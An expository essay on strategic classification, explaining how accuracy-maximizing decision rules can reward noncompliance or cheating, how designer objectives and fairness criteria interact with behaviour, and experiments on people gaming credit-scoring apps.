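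The office also has to stick to the rule it announced. Once the returns are in and only 7% of people have complied, an official deciding case by case would leave alone only the returns that score above about 3.0, almost the opposite of the announced rule. That would cut the number of mistakes from 130 to 74. A negative threshold is therefore practical only for a judge who cannot depart from it, perhaps because it is set by statute or by software that nobody can override, and taxpayers must believe that the office will apply it.

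But the office has almost as strong a temptation to break its promise under the ordinary rule as under the reversed one. After 91% of people have complied with the −0.26 cutoff, the office would do best to relax it to about −1.8, which would cut its mistakes from 148 to 88. A similar problem arises outside strategic settings. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows that researchers who choose a statistical decision rule for its guarantees in advance may often want to depart from it once they have seen the data. The need for commitment is therefore a reason to doubt much of the theory of announced rules, not reversed rules in particular.

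Another objection is that people would not tolerate the rule. For example, they would presumably not accept a tax office's amnesty for the most suspicious returns. Most of us think that better evidence of good behaviour should never hurt the person it concerns. Penn calls this requirement score monotonicity. If one piece of information makes it at least as likely as another that a person complied, it should give her at least as good a chance of acceptance. Penn observes that, in law, violations can look like capricious or arbitrary discrimination.

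A ban on such rules would work well in the running example, where the −0.26 cutoff would be the most accurate rule left. But auditing everybody satisfies score monotonicity, since it treats all scores alike, and it would be the most accurate rule left if the average cost of complying were 0.6. The ban would stop the office from rewarding dishonesty, but an office that aims only for accuracy may still give no reward for honesty.

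### Whether the example is too special

The negative threshold is less than two percentage points more accurate than the positive one, but compliance is 84 points lower under it. A sensible official who noticed this would surely choose the positive threshold, since she would only need to value an additional complying taxpayer a fortieth as much as a correct verdict to prefer it. Anyone who can change the aim can therefore avoid the negative threshold, and some aims rule out interior negative thresholds altogether. But if the official, or the software that searches for the best rule, considers only accuracy, even a tiny advantage is enough to select the negative threshold.

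The difference in accuracy can also be larger, and it can favour the ordinary rule. If compliers' scores centre on 1.5 instead of 1, the ordinary rule is 94% accurate and the other rule 87%. Better evidence does not remove the problem in general, though. Penn and Patty state that, for any positive reward and any signal accuracy, there is one distribution of costs for which the most accurate rule encourages compliance and another for which it discourages compliance. The result therefore does not depend on a particular choice of *r* or of score curves. Their claim does not establish how often real populations have costs of the second kind, and the examples here suggest that only populations in which few people would comply unprompted do.

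A more practical doubt is whether any judge could know enough to find the best rule. Penn and Patty deliberately set aside how the office would learn the distributions of costs and scores. An office that knew less might well miss the best rule, and its mistake could be harmful. If the average cost is really 0.45 but the office believes it is 0.5, it will accept scores below −1.55 when an ordinary cutoff would have been best. This mistake lowers its accuracy by only half a point but cuts compliance from 92% to 9%.

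Trial and error could also lead an office to a negative threshold, even if it knew nothing about costs. Suppose it now audits everybody, gets 84.1% of verdicts right, and wants to see whether it can safely audit fewer people. It first stops auditing returns that score above 3, the least suspicious ones. Some people begin to comply, but the office still audits most of them, so its accuracy falls to 80.0%. It then tries exempting returns that score below −2 instead, and its accuracy rises to 85.9%. An office that kept whichever change improved its accuracy would start to reward dishonesty, even if it didn't understand why the change worked.

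This assumes that taxpayers notice the change and respond sensibly. *Alternative microfoundations for strategic classification* criticizes combining standard classification theory with perfectly informed, rational agents, partly because such agents produce sudden jumps in how a population responds to a rule, which real data often do not show. Penn's model avoids these jumps because people's costs differ and compliance changes smoothly with the gap. But it still assumes that everyone knows the rule and can work out what complying is worth.

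If we relax that assumption in the running example, the ordinary rule loses more accuracy than the reversed one. Suppose a quarter of taxpayers ignore the rule and behave as they would without any incentive, so that 16% of them comply. The best positive threshold now gets 76% of verdicts right, down from 85%, because the inattentive taxpayers keep the compliance rate near 75%, and at that rate the office has to rely more on the score. The best negative threshold still gets 85% right, because its accuracy depends on low compliance and most of the inattentive taxpayers don't comply anyway.

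## Which objectives rule out a reversal, and how groups fare

An official who put even a small value on compliance would have avoided the reversed rule in the running example. To find out which aims avoid it in every population, Penn and Patty describe a designer's aim with four numbers, one for each kind of verdict. Each number is what the designer gains from a person who receives that verdict, and the designer picks the rule with the highest average gain. Four possible aims look like this:

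| Aim | Complied, accepted (A₁) | Complied, rejected (A₀) | Did not comply, accepted (B₀) | Did not comply, rejected (B₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compliance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision, with standard *p* | 1 | *p* | 0 | *p* |
| Predatory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Precision is the share of accepted people who complied. A designer with the numbers in the third row gains from accepting someone only if the chance that the person complied is above *p*. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Democracy* gives the same numbers to an employer, who gains 1 from hiring a qualified worker, nothing from hiring an unqualified one, and a fixed amount in between from not hiring. A predatory designer gains only from rejecting people who have not complied. Penn and Patty give predatory towing and punitive late fees as examples.

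### The condition that accuracy breaks

Penn and Patty prove that a negative threshold with a finite cutoff is never the best rule if the four numbers meet these conditions:

- A₁ ≥ B₀: among the people it accepts, the designer likes compliers at least as much as noncompliers.
- A₀ ≥ B₁: among the people it rejects, the designer likes compliers at least as much as noncompliers.
- A₁ ≥ A₀ or B₁ ≥ B₀: for at least one of the two kinds of people, the designer likes the correct verdict at least as much as the wrong one. (The paper's commentary asks for this to hold for both kinds, but the theorem and its proof need only one.)

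Accuracy violates only the condition A₀ ≥ B₁. Rejecting a noncomplier counts as a success and rejecting a complier as a mistake, so a rule scores higher on accuracy when the people it rejects are noncompliers. A tax office that judges its audits by the extra tax they bring in violates the same condition, because auditing an honest return brings in nothing.

To see why the conditions are enough, suppose an office replaces a negative threshold with a lottery that gives every return the same chance of being left alone. If the office likes accepting compliers, it can set that chance equal to the old FPR. Noncompliers then do as well as before, and compliers, whom the old rule accepted less often, do better. If the office likes rejecting noncompliers, it can use the old TPR instead, so that compliers do as well as before and noncompliers do worse. Either way the office has lost nothing, even before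 anyone changes behaviour. But a lottery gives nobody a reason to avoid complying, so some people return to compliance, and the office likes compliers at least as much as noncompliers whatever the verdict. The lottery's result is also an average of what the office would get by accepting everyone and by rejecting everyone, so one of those rules does at least as well. (The published proof lets people return to compliance before it changes the verdicts. That step can fail for a designer who likes accepting people, but the theorem still holds.)

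When people start complying again, the argument fails for a decision-maker who maximizes accuracy. If the lottery rejects most tax returns, it wrongly rejects most of the newly honest taxpayers.

To rule out a reversal in every population, an official would have to value an extra complying taxpayer at least as much as a correct verdict. In the running example, a fortieth as much was enough. Adding a bonus of *v* for each person who complies changes the numbers for accuracy to 1 + *v*, *v*, 0 and 1, so A₀ ≥ B₁ requires *v* to be at least 1.

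Penn and Patty also show that none of the conditions can be dropped. For each one, they construct a designer who breaks only that condition and does best with a negative threshold. In all three cases, half the population would comply unprompted. The first designer gains 1 from rejecting a noncomplier, 0.5 from rejecting a complier and nothing from accepting anyone. This breaks the same condition that accuracy breaks. With *r* = 6, rejecting everybody yields an average gain of 0.75, while accepting only scores below −1.3 yields 0.78 because it lowers compliance to 30%. The second designer gains twice as much from accepting a noncomplier as from accepting a complier, and the third prefers the wrong verdict for everybody.

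A designer whose payoffs violate a condition may still never use a reversed rule. Suppose a school prefers admitting any applicant to rejecting them, gaining 3 from admitting a complier, 2 from admitting a noncomplier, 1 from rejecting a noncomplier and 0 from rejecting a complier. These payoffs violate A₀ ≥ B₁, but the school always does better by admitting everyone than by using a negative threshold.

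### What a precision standard guarantees

A precision-seeking designer meets all the conditions because it gains *p* from every rejection, whether or not the rejected person complied. It can do better than *p* only by accepting people who complied, so it needs some people to comply.

When *p* is one half, precision and accuracy would lead to the same rule if behaviour were fixed, because both favour leaving a return alone exactly when it is more likely than not to be honest. They lead to very different rules when taxpayers respond. In the running example, the accuracy-maximizer accepts scores below −1.55, and 7% of people comply. The precision-seeker accepts scores above about −0.07, and 95% comply. The precision-seeker's verdicts are 84% accurate, about three points below those of the accuracy-maximizer's reversed rule.

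The theorem rules out reversed incentives but not weak ones. Suppose being left alone is worth only 1 instead of 4, and the office sets *p* at 90%. At a cutoff of 0.5, only 61% of the returns it leaves alone would be honest. The office does best with a cutoff of about 4.4, which leaves alone roughly one return in 15,000. Compliance then stays at 16%, the share who would comply anyway, whereas a cutoff of 0.5 would raise it to 41%. If the office saw only a two-valued flag that was right 69% of the time, it would audit everyone.

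An institution might instead keep maximizing accuracy but require a minimum precision. The theorem does not cover this combination, but the requirement often helps. With *r* back at 4, a minimum of 90% rules out the reversed rule, since fewer than 1% of the returns it leaves unaudited are honest. The best remaining rule is the ordinary cutoff of −0.26. But the minimum does not stop the office from auditing everybody when complying costs 0.6 on average, because a rule that accepts no one satisfies any precision requirement.

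### When a more punitive designer helps the people it judges

A designer's aim can be a poor guide to how well people do under its rule. In *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, Penn and Patty report that a designer who gains more from punishing people can sometimes leave all of them better off.

In an example from Penn and Patty's lecture slides, the evidence is very good. Scores centre on 1 for compliers and 0 for noncompliers, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Being accepted is worth 2, and costs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate cutoff, 0.462, accepts almost all compliers and almost no noncompliers, and 98% of people comply.

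Now suppose the designer also gains 0.5 from every rejection. Compliers score so high that rejecting many of them would take a much stricter rule, so the designer gets more rejections by making noncompliance more attractive. It lowers the cutoff to 0.125, which lets about 11% of noncompliers pass. Compliance falls to 96%, and the share of the population rejected rises from 2.3% to 3.3%. Even so, everyone is at least slightly better off in expectation, because compliers still pass and anyone who chooses not to comply now has some chance of passing.

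This benefit counts only the rewards and costs of the people being judged. The share who do not comply rises from 2.3% to 3.7%, and if compliance means paying tax, everyone who relies on public services bears the loss. The benefit also holds only for a narrow range of values. If the designer gained 0.6 from each rejection instead of 0.5, it would do best by rejecting everybody. Compliance would then fall to 50%, and nobody would receive the reward.

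### Opposite incentives for two groups

A designer that can see which group a person belongs to may use a different rule for each group. In another example from the slides, Penn and Patty compare two groups whose average costs of complying are 0.5 and 0.75, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Being accepted is worth 5, so the difference in average cost is only one twentieth of the reward. The higher-cost group is the population in Penn's example with *r* = 5, and scores follow the same curves as before. The most accurate rule for each group gives these results:

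| | Lower-cost group | Higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores accepted | Above −0.2 | Below −1.4 |
| Compliance with no incentive | 31% | 23% |
| Compliance under the rule | 85% | 13% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 80% |
| TPR | 88% | Under 1% |
| FPR | 58% | 8% |

The 8-point difference in compliance has grown to 72 points. A reviewer who compared only accuracy would find the two rules almost equally good. But the true positive rates show that an honest person will probably be accepted in the lower-cost group and almost certainly rejected in the higher-cost group.

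Pairs of groups like this exist for any positive reward and any signal accuracy. Earlier research had found opposite effects on groups that differ in how hard it is for them to fake a score, but it held people's true behaviour fixed.

Preventing the designer from using group membership would solve the problem in this example. If the groups are the same size, the best common rule accepts scores above about −0.15. Then 86% of the lower-cost group and 80% of the higher-cost group comply. Overall accuracy is 80.0%, compared with 80.6% under separate rules. This works only because an ordinary rule is the most accurate one for the combined population. In a population where few people would comply unprompted, a common rule could discourage both groups from complying.

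Penn and Patty's "aligned incentives" criterion addresses the problem directly, but they have described it in two ways. In their summary of the journal article, an algorithm satisfies it by offering similar incentives to people in different groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* instead compares each group's compliance with its own level under no incentive. Auditing everybody satisfies both versions, but an office that rewarded low scores equally in both groups would meet only the article's. An office with an incentive gap of 38 points in one group and 15 in the other would meet the later version, but its incentives would hardly be similar.

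### Equal error rates through unequal stakes

Most research on algorithmic fairness compares error rates across groups without asking how people respond to the algorithm. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) traces much of this research to a dispute over COMPAS, an algorithm that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was more likely to label low-risk defendants as high risk if they were Black than if they were white. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that defendants labelled high risk were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

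ProPublica was asking for error-rate balance, which means that TPR and FPR are the same in each group. Northpointe was defending predictive parity, which means that a verdict is equally informative in each group. Two sets of researchers soon proved that, except in special cases, no rule can satisfy both if the groups behave differently. For example, suppose the tax office uses the 0.5 cutoff in a town where 80% of returns are honest and in another where 20% are. TPR is 69% and FPR is 31% in both. But of the returns the office leaves alone, 90% are honest in the first town and 36% in the second.

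Patty and Penn connect equal error rates and predictive parity to whether people would rather belong to another group. Suppose people's preferences do not depend on their group. If nobody would want to switch groups before being judged, the rule must have equal error rates. Predictive parity ensures that nobody would want to switch after receiving a verdict. Equal error rates also give people in every group the same incentive to comply, as long as the stakes are the same.

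The impossibility proofs assume that each group's compliance rate is fixed. In their April 2026 paper, Penn and Patty let the designer change it by varying the stakes, *r*, between groups. They prove that for any two groups, some combination of rules and stakes achieves both equal error rates and predictive parity without reducing either group's compliance below what it would be with no incentive.

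Their method has two steps. The designer first equalizes the groups' error rates by randomizing some verdicts. Suppose the tax office has better evidence about group Y, with compliers' scores centred on 2 instead of 1. It could apply a cutoff of 1 to Y, then reverse 22% of the verdicts at random. Y's TPR and FPR would become 69% and 31%, the same as group X's under the 0.5 cutoff. This discards good evidence and reduces Y's incentive gap from 68 points to 38. Penn and Patty say they designed their version of this step to be easy to analyse, not to be the best available.

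The designer then adjusts the stakes until both groups comply at the same rate. Suppose the average cost of complying is 0 in X and 1 in Y, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If being left alone is worth 4 to people in X, it must be worth about 6.6 to people in Y. Then 94% of each group complies, and about 97% of the returns the office leaves alone in each group are honest. In Penn and Patty's version of this example, the stakes for X are zero, so the verdict makes no difference to anyone in X, and half of each group complies.

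Penn and Patty show that equal stakes can equalize compliance if the groups' cost distributions cross, meaning that at some cost the same share of each group has costs at or below it. If Y's costs are higher throughout the distribution, as in the example above, the stakes must differ. But suppose X's costs average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, while Y's average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. In both groups, 84% of people have costs of 2 or less, so stakes that make compliance worth exactly 2 will get 84% of each group to comply.

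If the groups' cost distributions cross only at a negative cost, equal stakes can equalize behaviour only by discouraging compliance. For example, when Y's average cost is −1 instead of 1, 50% of X and 84% of Y would comply without an incentive. To equalize compliance, the designer has to make acceptance a penalty, which reduces compliance to 16% in both groups. This satisfies equal stakes, equal error rates and predictive parity, but it doesn't clearly help anyone.

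### Whether stakes should differ

Penn and Patty point out that governments already use unequal stakes, though they do not recommend them. Some fines rise with income, and means-tested benefits depend on it. A government can also change a fine much more easily than it can change the private burden of compliance. Penn and Patty compare the question to US discrimination law. They read *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) as requiring a justification for neutral rules that affect groups unequally, and as accepting that unequal treatment may sometimes be warranted as a remedy.

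The objection is that the same verdict has different consequences for people in different groups. In the example with stakes of 4 and 6.6, the office wrongly audits 31% of the honest people in each group. If it created the difference in stakes with heavier fines for Y, innocent people in Y would suffer more from its mistakes, although complying already costs them more. If it used larger rewards, honest people in Y would gain. The incentive to comply is the same either way, so a government that wanted to help the disadvantaged group would have a strong reason to use rewards, if it could pay for them. It would also need to know how the costs of complying are distributed in each group, and a mistake about them would leave the groups' compliance rates unequal.

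The outcome also depends on who sets the stakes. In their 2023 working paper, Penn and Patty observe that democratic regulation usually changes an algorithm's stakes instead of its details. For example, ending cash bail lowers the stakes of a pretrial risk score. They model a population that votes on the stakes, with penalties funding the rewards. In equilibrium, every rule that uses the evidence at all then leads to the compliance rate that the median voter wants. If the designer is predatory and the median voter values compliance, voters can disable the algorithm by setting the stakes to zero. But voting can also lead to zero stakes when the median voter and the designer would both be better off with a working rule. The model applies the same stakes to everyone. If a majority could vote on separate stakes for a minority, it would be choosing penalties that its own members would never face.

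## Cheating that costs less than compliance

In the cases so far, people could raise their scores only by complying. Many can also cheat by faking the evidence, which is usually easier than complying. The effects of faking are easiest to see when quality is fixed, because faking is then the only way to change a score.

### A cutoff that expects faking

Suppose a school wants to admit applicants whose quality is at least 0.5, and quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An honest applicant's score equals her quality, but a share *g* of applicants know how to add up to 0.2 to theirs. If the school sets a cutoff *t* between 0.5 and 0.7, it wrongly admits fakers whose quality lies between *t* − 0.2 and 0.5. It also wrongly rejects honest applicants whose quality lies between 0.5 and *t*. The share of wrong verdicts is therefore

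*g* × (0.7 − *t*) + (1 − *g*) × (*t* − 0.5).

Raising the cutoff slightly removes mistakes in proportion to *g*, the share of applicants who can fake, and adds them in proportion to 1 − *g*. The most accurate cutoff is therefore 0.5 if fewer than half of applicants can fake and 0.7 if more than half can.

| Share who can fake | Mistakes at cutoff 0.5 | Mistakes at cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
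| 40% | 8% | 12% |
| 60% | 12% | 8% |
| 100% | 20% | 0% |

Suppose two applicants both have quality 0.6, which makes them qualified. Under the 0.5 cutoff, the school admits both. Under the 0.7 cutoff, it admits the one who fakes and rejects the one who doesn't, just as the tax office audited only the more honest of two equally mistaken shopkeepers. The school rejects the honest applicant because it sees only scores, and most applicants who score 0.6 are now fakers of quality 0.4.

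The stricter cutoff also changes who has a reason to fake. At 0.5, faking helps unqualified applicants with a quality between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.7, those applicants can't reach the cutoff even by faking, but qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 can.

If people can learn to fake, each cutoff creates more fakers. Suppose 40% of applicants can fake at first, so the school sets its cutoff at 0.5. The unqualified applicants who would benefit then learn to fake, and mistakes rise from 8% to 20%. The school raises the cutoff to 0.7, which reduces mistakes to 12%, all of them rejections of honest, qualified people. Those people then learn to fake too. The school now makes no mistakes, but every applicant it admits with a quality below 0.7 has faked a score.

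Hardt and colleagues' model produces this kind of equilibrium when everyone can fake at a cost. Jury assumes that each Contestant will fake whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, so it sets the cutoff high enough that only qualified Contestants gain by faking. Braverman and Garg give an example with scores from 1 to 100, in which 50 qualifies and each extra point costs a third of the value of acceptance. A cutoff of 52 gives perfect accuracy. Someone at 49 would need three points, which would cost as much as acceptance is worth, so they have no reason to fake. People at 50 and 51 fake the points they need, although a judge who could see their true scores would have accepted them without any faking.

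A school that doesn't know *g* could choose a cutoff of 0.6, which gets 10% of verdicts wrong whatever the share of fakers. That cutoff is the most accurate only when exactly half of applicants can fake, but it limits the damage from guessing *g* wrong. It would also admit both applicants of quality 0.6.

### Who bears the cost

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Dragan and colleagues, 2018) measures how a stricter rule affects people who deserve acceptance. Its "social burden" is the sum of the least effort each qualified person needs to get in. The paper proves that when an institution gains by guarding against strategic behaviour, the social burden must rise. In the school's case, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves 40% of qualified applicants below it. They need to add 0.1 to their scores on average, whereas at 0.5 they needed to add nothing.

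Braverman and Garg prefer to count only the effort that qualified people actually make. An honest applicant of quality 0.6 who loses her place because she refuses to fake adds to the social burden measured by Milli and colleagues, but not to Braverman and Garg's total. Social burden seems the better measure for a rule that punishes honesty, since it doesn't fall when people give up.

The burden also depends on who can fake cheaply. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study groups whose costs of faking differ. Braverman and Garg report one of that paper's more surprising findings, that subsidizing a disadvantaged group's faking costs can leave the group worse off. The school example shows how this can happen.

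Suppose 40% of applicants come from rich families and can add 0.2 to their scores, while the other 60% can add nothing. The best common cutoff is 0.5. A charity then pays for coaching that lets the poorer applicants add 0.1, and the best cutoff rises to 0.6. The school admits the same poorer applicants as before, those with a quality of at least 0.5, but the ones between 0.5 and 0.6 now need the coaching to get in. Richer applicants gain nothing either, and some of the unqualified ones lose their places. Only the school benefits, because its mistakes fall from 8% to 4%.

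A single cutoff for everyone tends to suit the larger group. Braverman and Garg construct cases in which a minority gets less accurate decisions, both when its members find faking harder than the majority does and when they find it easier. In the school example, if only the majority can fake, the school chooses a cutoff of 0.7 and wrongly rejects 20% of the minority. If only the minority can fake, the school chooses 0.5 and wrongly admits 20% of the minority. Accuracy for the minority is 80% in both cases, though its members would mind being wrongly rejected more than being wrongly admitted.

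### Relying less on evidence that people can fake

A yes-or-no cutoff makes faking especially attractive, because a few extra points can turn a no into a yes. A judge who can vary the decision by degrees, as a bank does when setting an interest rate or credit limit, can make each point worth less.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a judge who wants to know each person's natural score but observes a score that the person can inflate. The judge's decision rises by *β* for every point of the observed score, and people inflate their scores in proportion to *β* and to their own gaming ability. The judge could subtract the inflation if it were the same for everyone, but gaming ability varies, so a high observed score may come from a high natural score or from high gaming ability.

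A naive judge estimates *β* using data from before anyone games the score. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, she finds that one point of score predicts one point of quality, so she sets *β* at 1. People then start gaming, which makes the scores less informative. If she keeps re-estimating, she may settle at 0.7, where the best fit to the data is the rule she already uses. Frankel and Kartik prove that she can do better by committing to a flatter rule, say 0.6. Once people have responded to that rule, the best fit to the data will be about 0.75, but she must keep using 0.6.

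These numbers are easy to reproduce. Suppose natural scores have a variance of 1, and gaming ability has a variance of 0.875 and is unrelated to quality. If each person's score equals her natural score plus *β* times her gaming ability, the judge's average squared error is

(1 − *β*)² + 0.875 × *β*⁴.

The first term is the error from underusing the score, and the second is the error from letting faked points into the decision. The total error is 0.88 when *β* is 1, 0.30 when it is 0.7 and 0.27 when it is 0.6. Near 0.7 the rule already fits the data, so flattening it slightly adds almost no error directly but reduces gaming straight away.

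In this model, a judge who pursues accuracy rewards gaming less, the opposite of what happened at the school. The result depends on the judge committing to her rule, and Frankel and Kartik note that a single bank among many would only hurt itself by ignoring information that its competitors use. It also depends on gaming ability being a separate trait from quality. If better people always found it easier to raise their scores, a judge could still work out everyone's quality and would have no reason to flatten the rule.

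A judge who can only accept or reject can flatten the rule by randomizing some decisions. Suppose every applicant to the school can fake a higher score, and each added hundredth of a point costs a twentieth of what a place is worth, so adding 0.2 costs as much as a place is worth. The strict cutoff of 0.7 is perfectly accurate, but qualified applicants with a quality between 0.5 and 0.7 spend, on average, half the value of a place to get in.

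The school could instead admit nobody who scores below 0.4 and everybody who scores above 0.6, with the chance of admission rising steadily in between. An extra hundredth of a point would raise an applicant's chance by five percentage points, a gain worth exactly what the hundredth costs to fake, so nobody gains by faking. 95% of the lottery's decisions are correct. It wrongly admits some applicants of quality 0.45 and wrongly rejects some of quality 0.55, but it admits the honest applicant of quality 0.6.

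Braverman and Garg prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about costs, some rule of this kind always maximizes efficiency, which they define as accuracy minus what qualified people spend on faking. Here the lottery's efficiency is 95%. The strict cutoff's is 90%, because the spending averages a tenth of the value of a place per applicant. A school that cares only about accuracy will still choose the strict cutoff, but it would prefer the lottery if it counted applicants' spending at more than half its value.

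Randomness can also improve accuracy. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, half the applicants are qualified and score 2, while the rest score 1 but can fake a 2 for half the value of acceptance. Any fixed rule gets only half of its verdicts right, because if it accepts only 2s, every applicant with a 1 fakes a 2. If the judge accepts all the 2s and a random half of the 1s, faking is no longer worthwhile, and 75% of verdicts are right.

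The judge has a reason to abandon this lottery once nobody has faked. Noisier evidence can also deter faking, without requiring a promise from the judge. Suppose the test in the last example records the wrong score a quarter of the time, and the judge accepts everyone with a recorded 2. Faking now raises an applicant's chance of acceptance from 25% to 75%. That gain only matches the cost of faking, so again nobody fakes, and 75% of verdicts are right. The judge can't do better by changing the rule afterwards, because the judge sees only the recorded scores. Braverman and Garg show that noise can also make verdicts equally accurate for two groups with different costs of faking. They think a regulator could more easily limit what an institution sees than stop it from using what it has seen.

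Noise shrinks the incentive gap, so when people can comply as well as fake, it weakens their reason to do either. These examples don't show this drawback because they hold quality fixed.

### Comply, cheat or do nothing

In the full version of Penn and Patty's model, cheating costs a fraction *κ* (the Greek letter kappa) of what complying would cost the same person, *c*. Write *S*₁, *S*ᵪ and *S*₀ for the chances that the rule accepts someone who complies, someone who cheats and someone who does nothing. Some people will cheat whenever

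(*S*ᵪ − *S*₀) / (*S*₁ − *S*₀) > *κ*.

The left side is the share of compliance's advantage that cheating delivers, and the right side is the share of its cost. If cheating delivers 89% of the advantage for 40% of the cost, it will have customers. They come from the middle of the population. People with low costs comply, and those with very high costs may find even cheating too much trouble. For someone choosing between complying and cheating, complying is worthwhile if

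*c* ≤ *r* × (*S*₁ − *S*ᵪ) / (1 − *κ*).

When people can cheat, compliance depends on how well the rule separates compliers from their imitators, rather than on TPR minus FPR, which measures how much more often the rule gives a positive decision to compliers than to everyone else.

One of Penn and Patty's examples illustrates the damage. Being accepted is worth 3, and the cost of complying follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so half the population would comply without any reward. Scores centre on 0 for people who do nothing and on 2 for people who comply, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If people could only comply or do nothing, a cutoff score of 1 would get 98% of them to comply.

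Now suppose cheating costs 40% as much as complying, and cheats' scores centre on 1.75. Under the same cutoff, only 63% of people comply. A judge who wants as much compliance as possible has to be stricter than before and raise the cutoff to 1.875, halfway between the centres of the cheats' and compliers' scores. Even then, only 69% comply, and almost half of them are rejected. No other rule can get more people to comply, because none separates compliers from cheats any better.

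Compliance depends heavily on how much cheating costs. Under a cutoff of 1.11, about 65% comply when cheating costs 40% as much as complying. If it cost 80% as much, 87% would comply, and if it cost about 89% as much, cheating would stop. Making fraud take more work could therefore achieve more than any change to the cutoff.

### Why two cutoffs are enough

Without cheating, some threshold rule was always at least as accurate as any other rule. Penn and Patty prove in Theorem 3 that, with cheating, the best rule is either a threshold or a two-cut rule, provided the three score curves belong to a certain family, which includes bell curves with equal spreads.

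Whether the judge benefits from accepting people with a given score depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the three curves' heights at that score. The weights reflect how many people choose each action and how the rule affects those choices, but they are the same at every score. With two curves, the sum can change sign only once, which gives a single cutoff. With three, it can change sign twice, so the judge may want to accept only a middle band of scores or reject only a middle band.

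Braverman and Garg had already found a case in which it helps to treat the lowest scores better than the middle ones. Applicants score 1, 2 or 3 in equal numbers, and those at 2 and 3 are qualified. A person at 1 can move to 2 for free, but reaching 3 costs 0.9 of the value of acceptance. The judge accepts every 3, rejects every 2 and accepts a tenth of the 1s. That small chance of acceptance is enough to keep people at 1 from moving to 3, while people at 2 still move. The rule is 97% accurate, while no rule that always treats higher scores at least as well as lower ones gets more than two-thirds right. But the people at 2, who were already qualified, lose nine-tenths of the value of acceptance in order to be accepted.

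### Paying would-be cheats to do nothing

Penn and Patty's example with a reward of 3 produces a similar rule. The most accurate threshold accepts scores above 1.11. They found a more accurate rule that rejects only scores between −0.04 and 1.28 and accepts everything on either side. For every 1,000 people, the two rules have these effects:

| | Accept above 1.11 | Reject only −0.04 to 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
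| People who comply | 645 | 632 |
| People who cheat | 355 | 209 |
| People who do nothing | fewer than 1 | 159 |
| Compliers accepted | 81% | 78% |
| Cheats accepted | 74% | 72% |
| Those who do nothing accepted | 13% | 58% |
| Accuracy | 61.7% | 62.1% |

Cheating falls from 35% of the population to 21%, but none of the former cheats start to comply, and compliance falls by about one percentage point. People stop cheating because the rule now accepts most of those who make no effort. The judge wrongly accepts many of them, but accuracy still improves because they are easier to distinguish from compliers by score than cheats are.

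Penn and Patty report accuracies of 61% and 62%, but the unrounded gain is less than half a percentage point. The effects on people are larger. Someone whose cost of complying is 1.5 is better off by about 0.14 when she stops cheating and does nothing, while every complier loses about 0.09. The rule also accepts a person who scores −0.5 and rejects one who scores 1.2, although the second is far more likely to have complied.

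Penn and Patty mention a more familiar alternative, an ordinary cutoff combined with a lottery for scarce places, which can also deter cheating, with some loss of efficiency.

### Paying people to cheat

A two-cut rule can also reward cheating, and Penn and Patty give an example in which doing so makes the rule more accurate. The costs and reward are the same as in the tax office example. Scores centre on 0 for people who do nothing, 1.5 for cheats and 2 for compliers, and cheating costs 60% as much as complying. The most accurate threshold rule is a negative rule, which accepts scores below about −1.5. Under this rule, 87% of verdicts are correct, 6.5% of people comply and almost nobody cheats.

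The rule they found to be better accepts only scores from 0.85 to 1.08. It is 88% accurate, and compliance stays at 6.5%, but now about 18% of people cheat. The acceptance rates explain why:

- cheats: 7.9%
- people who do nothing: 5.8%
- compliers: 5.4%

The rule rejects nearly everyone, but cheats have the highest chance of acceptance and compliers the lowest. As with the negative threshold, the judge gains from having fewer compliers, not from cheating in itself. Rewarding cheating helps because it gives people who were close to complying an attractive alternative. Accepting a narrow band of middle scores also wrongly accepts fewer of the people who do nothing than accepting the lowest scores would.

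More than half of the people who cheat under this rule would have complied if the judge had ignored the scores. In the model, people who would comply unprompted have a negative cost of complying, meaning they get satisfaction from it. Because the cost of cheating is a fixed fraction of the cost of complying, they oddly also get satisfaction from cheating, 60% as much as from complying.

That assumption is hard to defend for a taxpayer who pays because she believes in paying. If cheating gave such people no satisfaction, the same rule would get only 84% of verdicts right, slightly fewer than rejecting everyone would. The negative threshold would still get 87% right. This example is therefore much more fragile than the one in which the rule discourages cheating, although another middle band might do well under this new assumption.

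In each example, Penn and Patty's two-cut rule beat every other two-cut rule that they calculated, but they could not prove that none is better. They did verify that both rules beat every threshold. Together with Theorem 3, this means that the most accurate rule in each example must be a two-cut rule, though its cutoffs may differ from the ones they found.

### Paying Kenyans to look like high earners

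People fake evidence when a rule gives them a reason to. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that after a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning them by 16%, apparently to look poorer. It also cites research from Colombia, where officials manipulated a programme's eligibility scores after learning the formula, involving sums equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

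Björkegren and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether a rule that anticipates faking makes better decisions. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install an app that recorded their phone use. The app imitated Kenyan lenders' apps, which turn calls and texts into credit scores. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for appearing to have a particular characteristic. One weekly message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner".

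The experiment began with weeks in which phone use did not affect pay. The researchers then paid randomly chosen participants to change single habits, which showed how easily people could fake each one. Texts were very easy to fake. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during the working day. The most skilled tenth of participants found faking at least twice as easy as the least skilled tenth, so Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan's model makes a realistic assumption that faking is harder for some people than for others.

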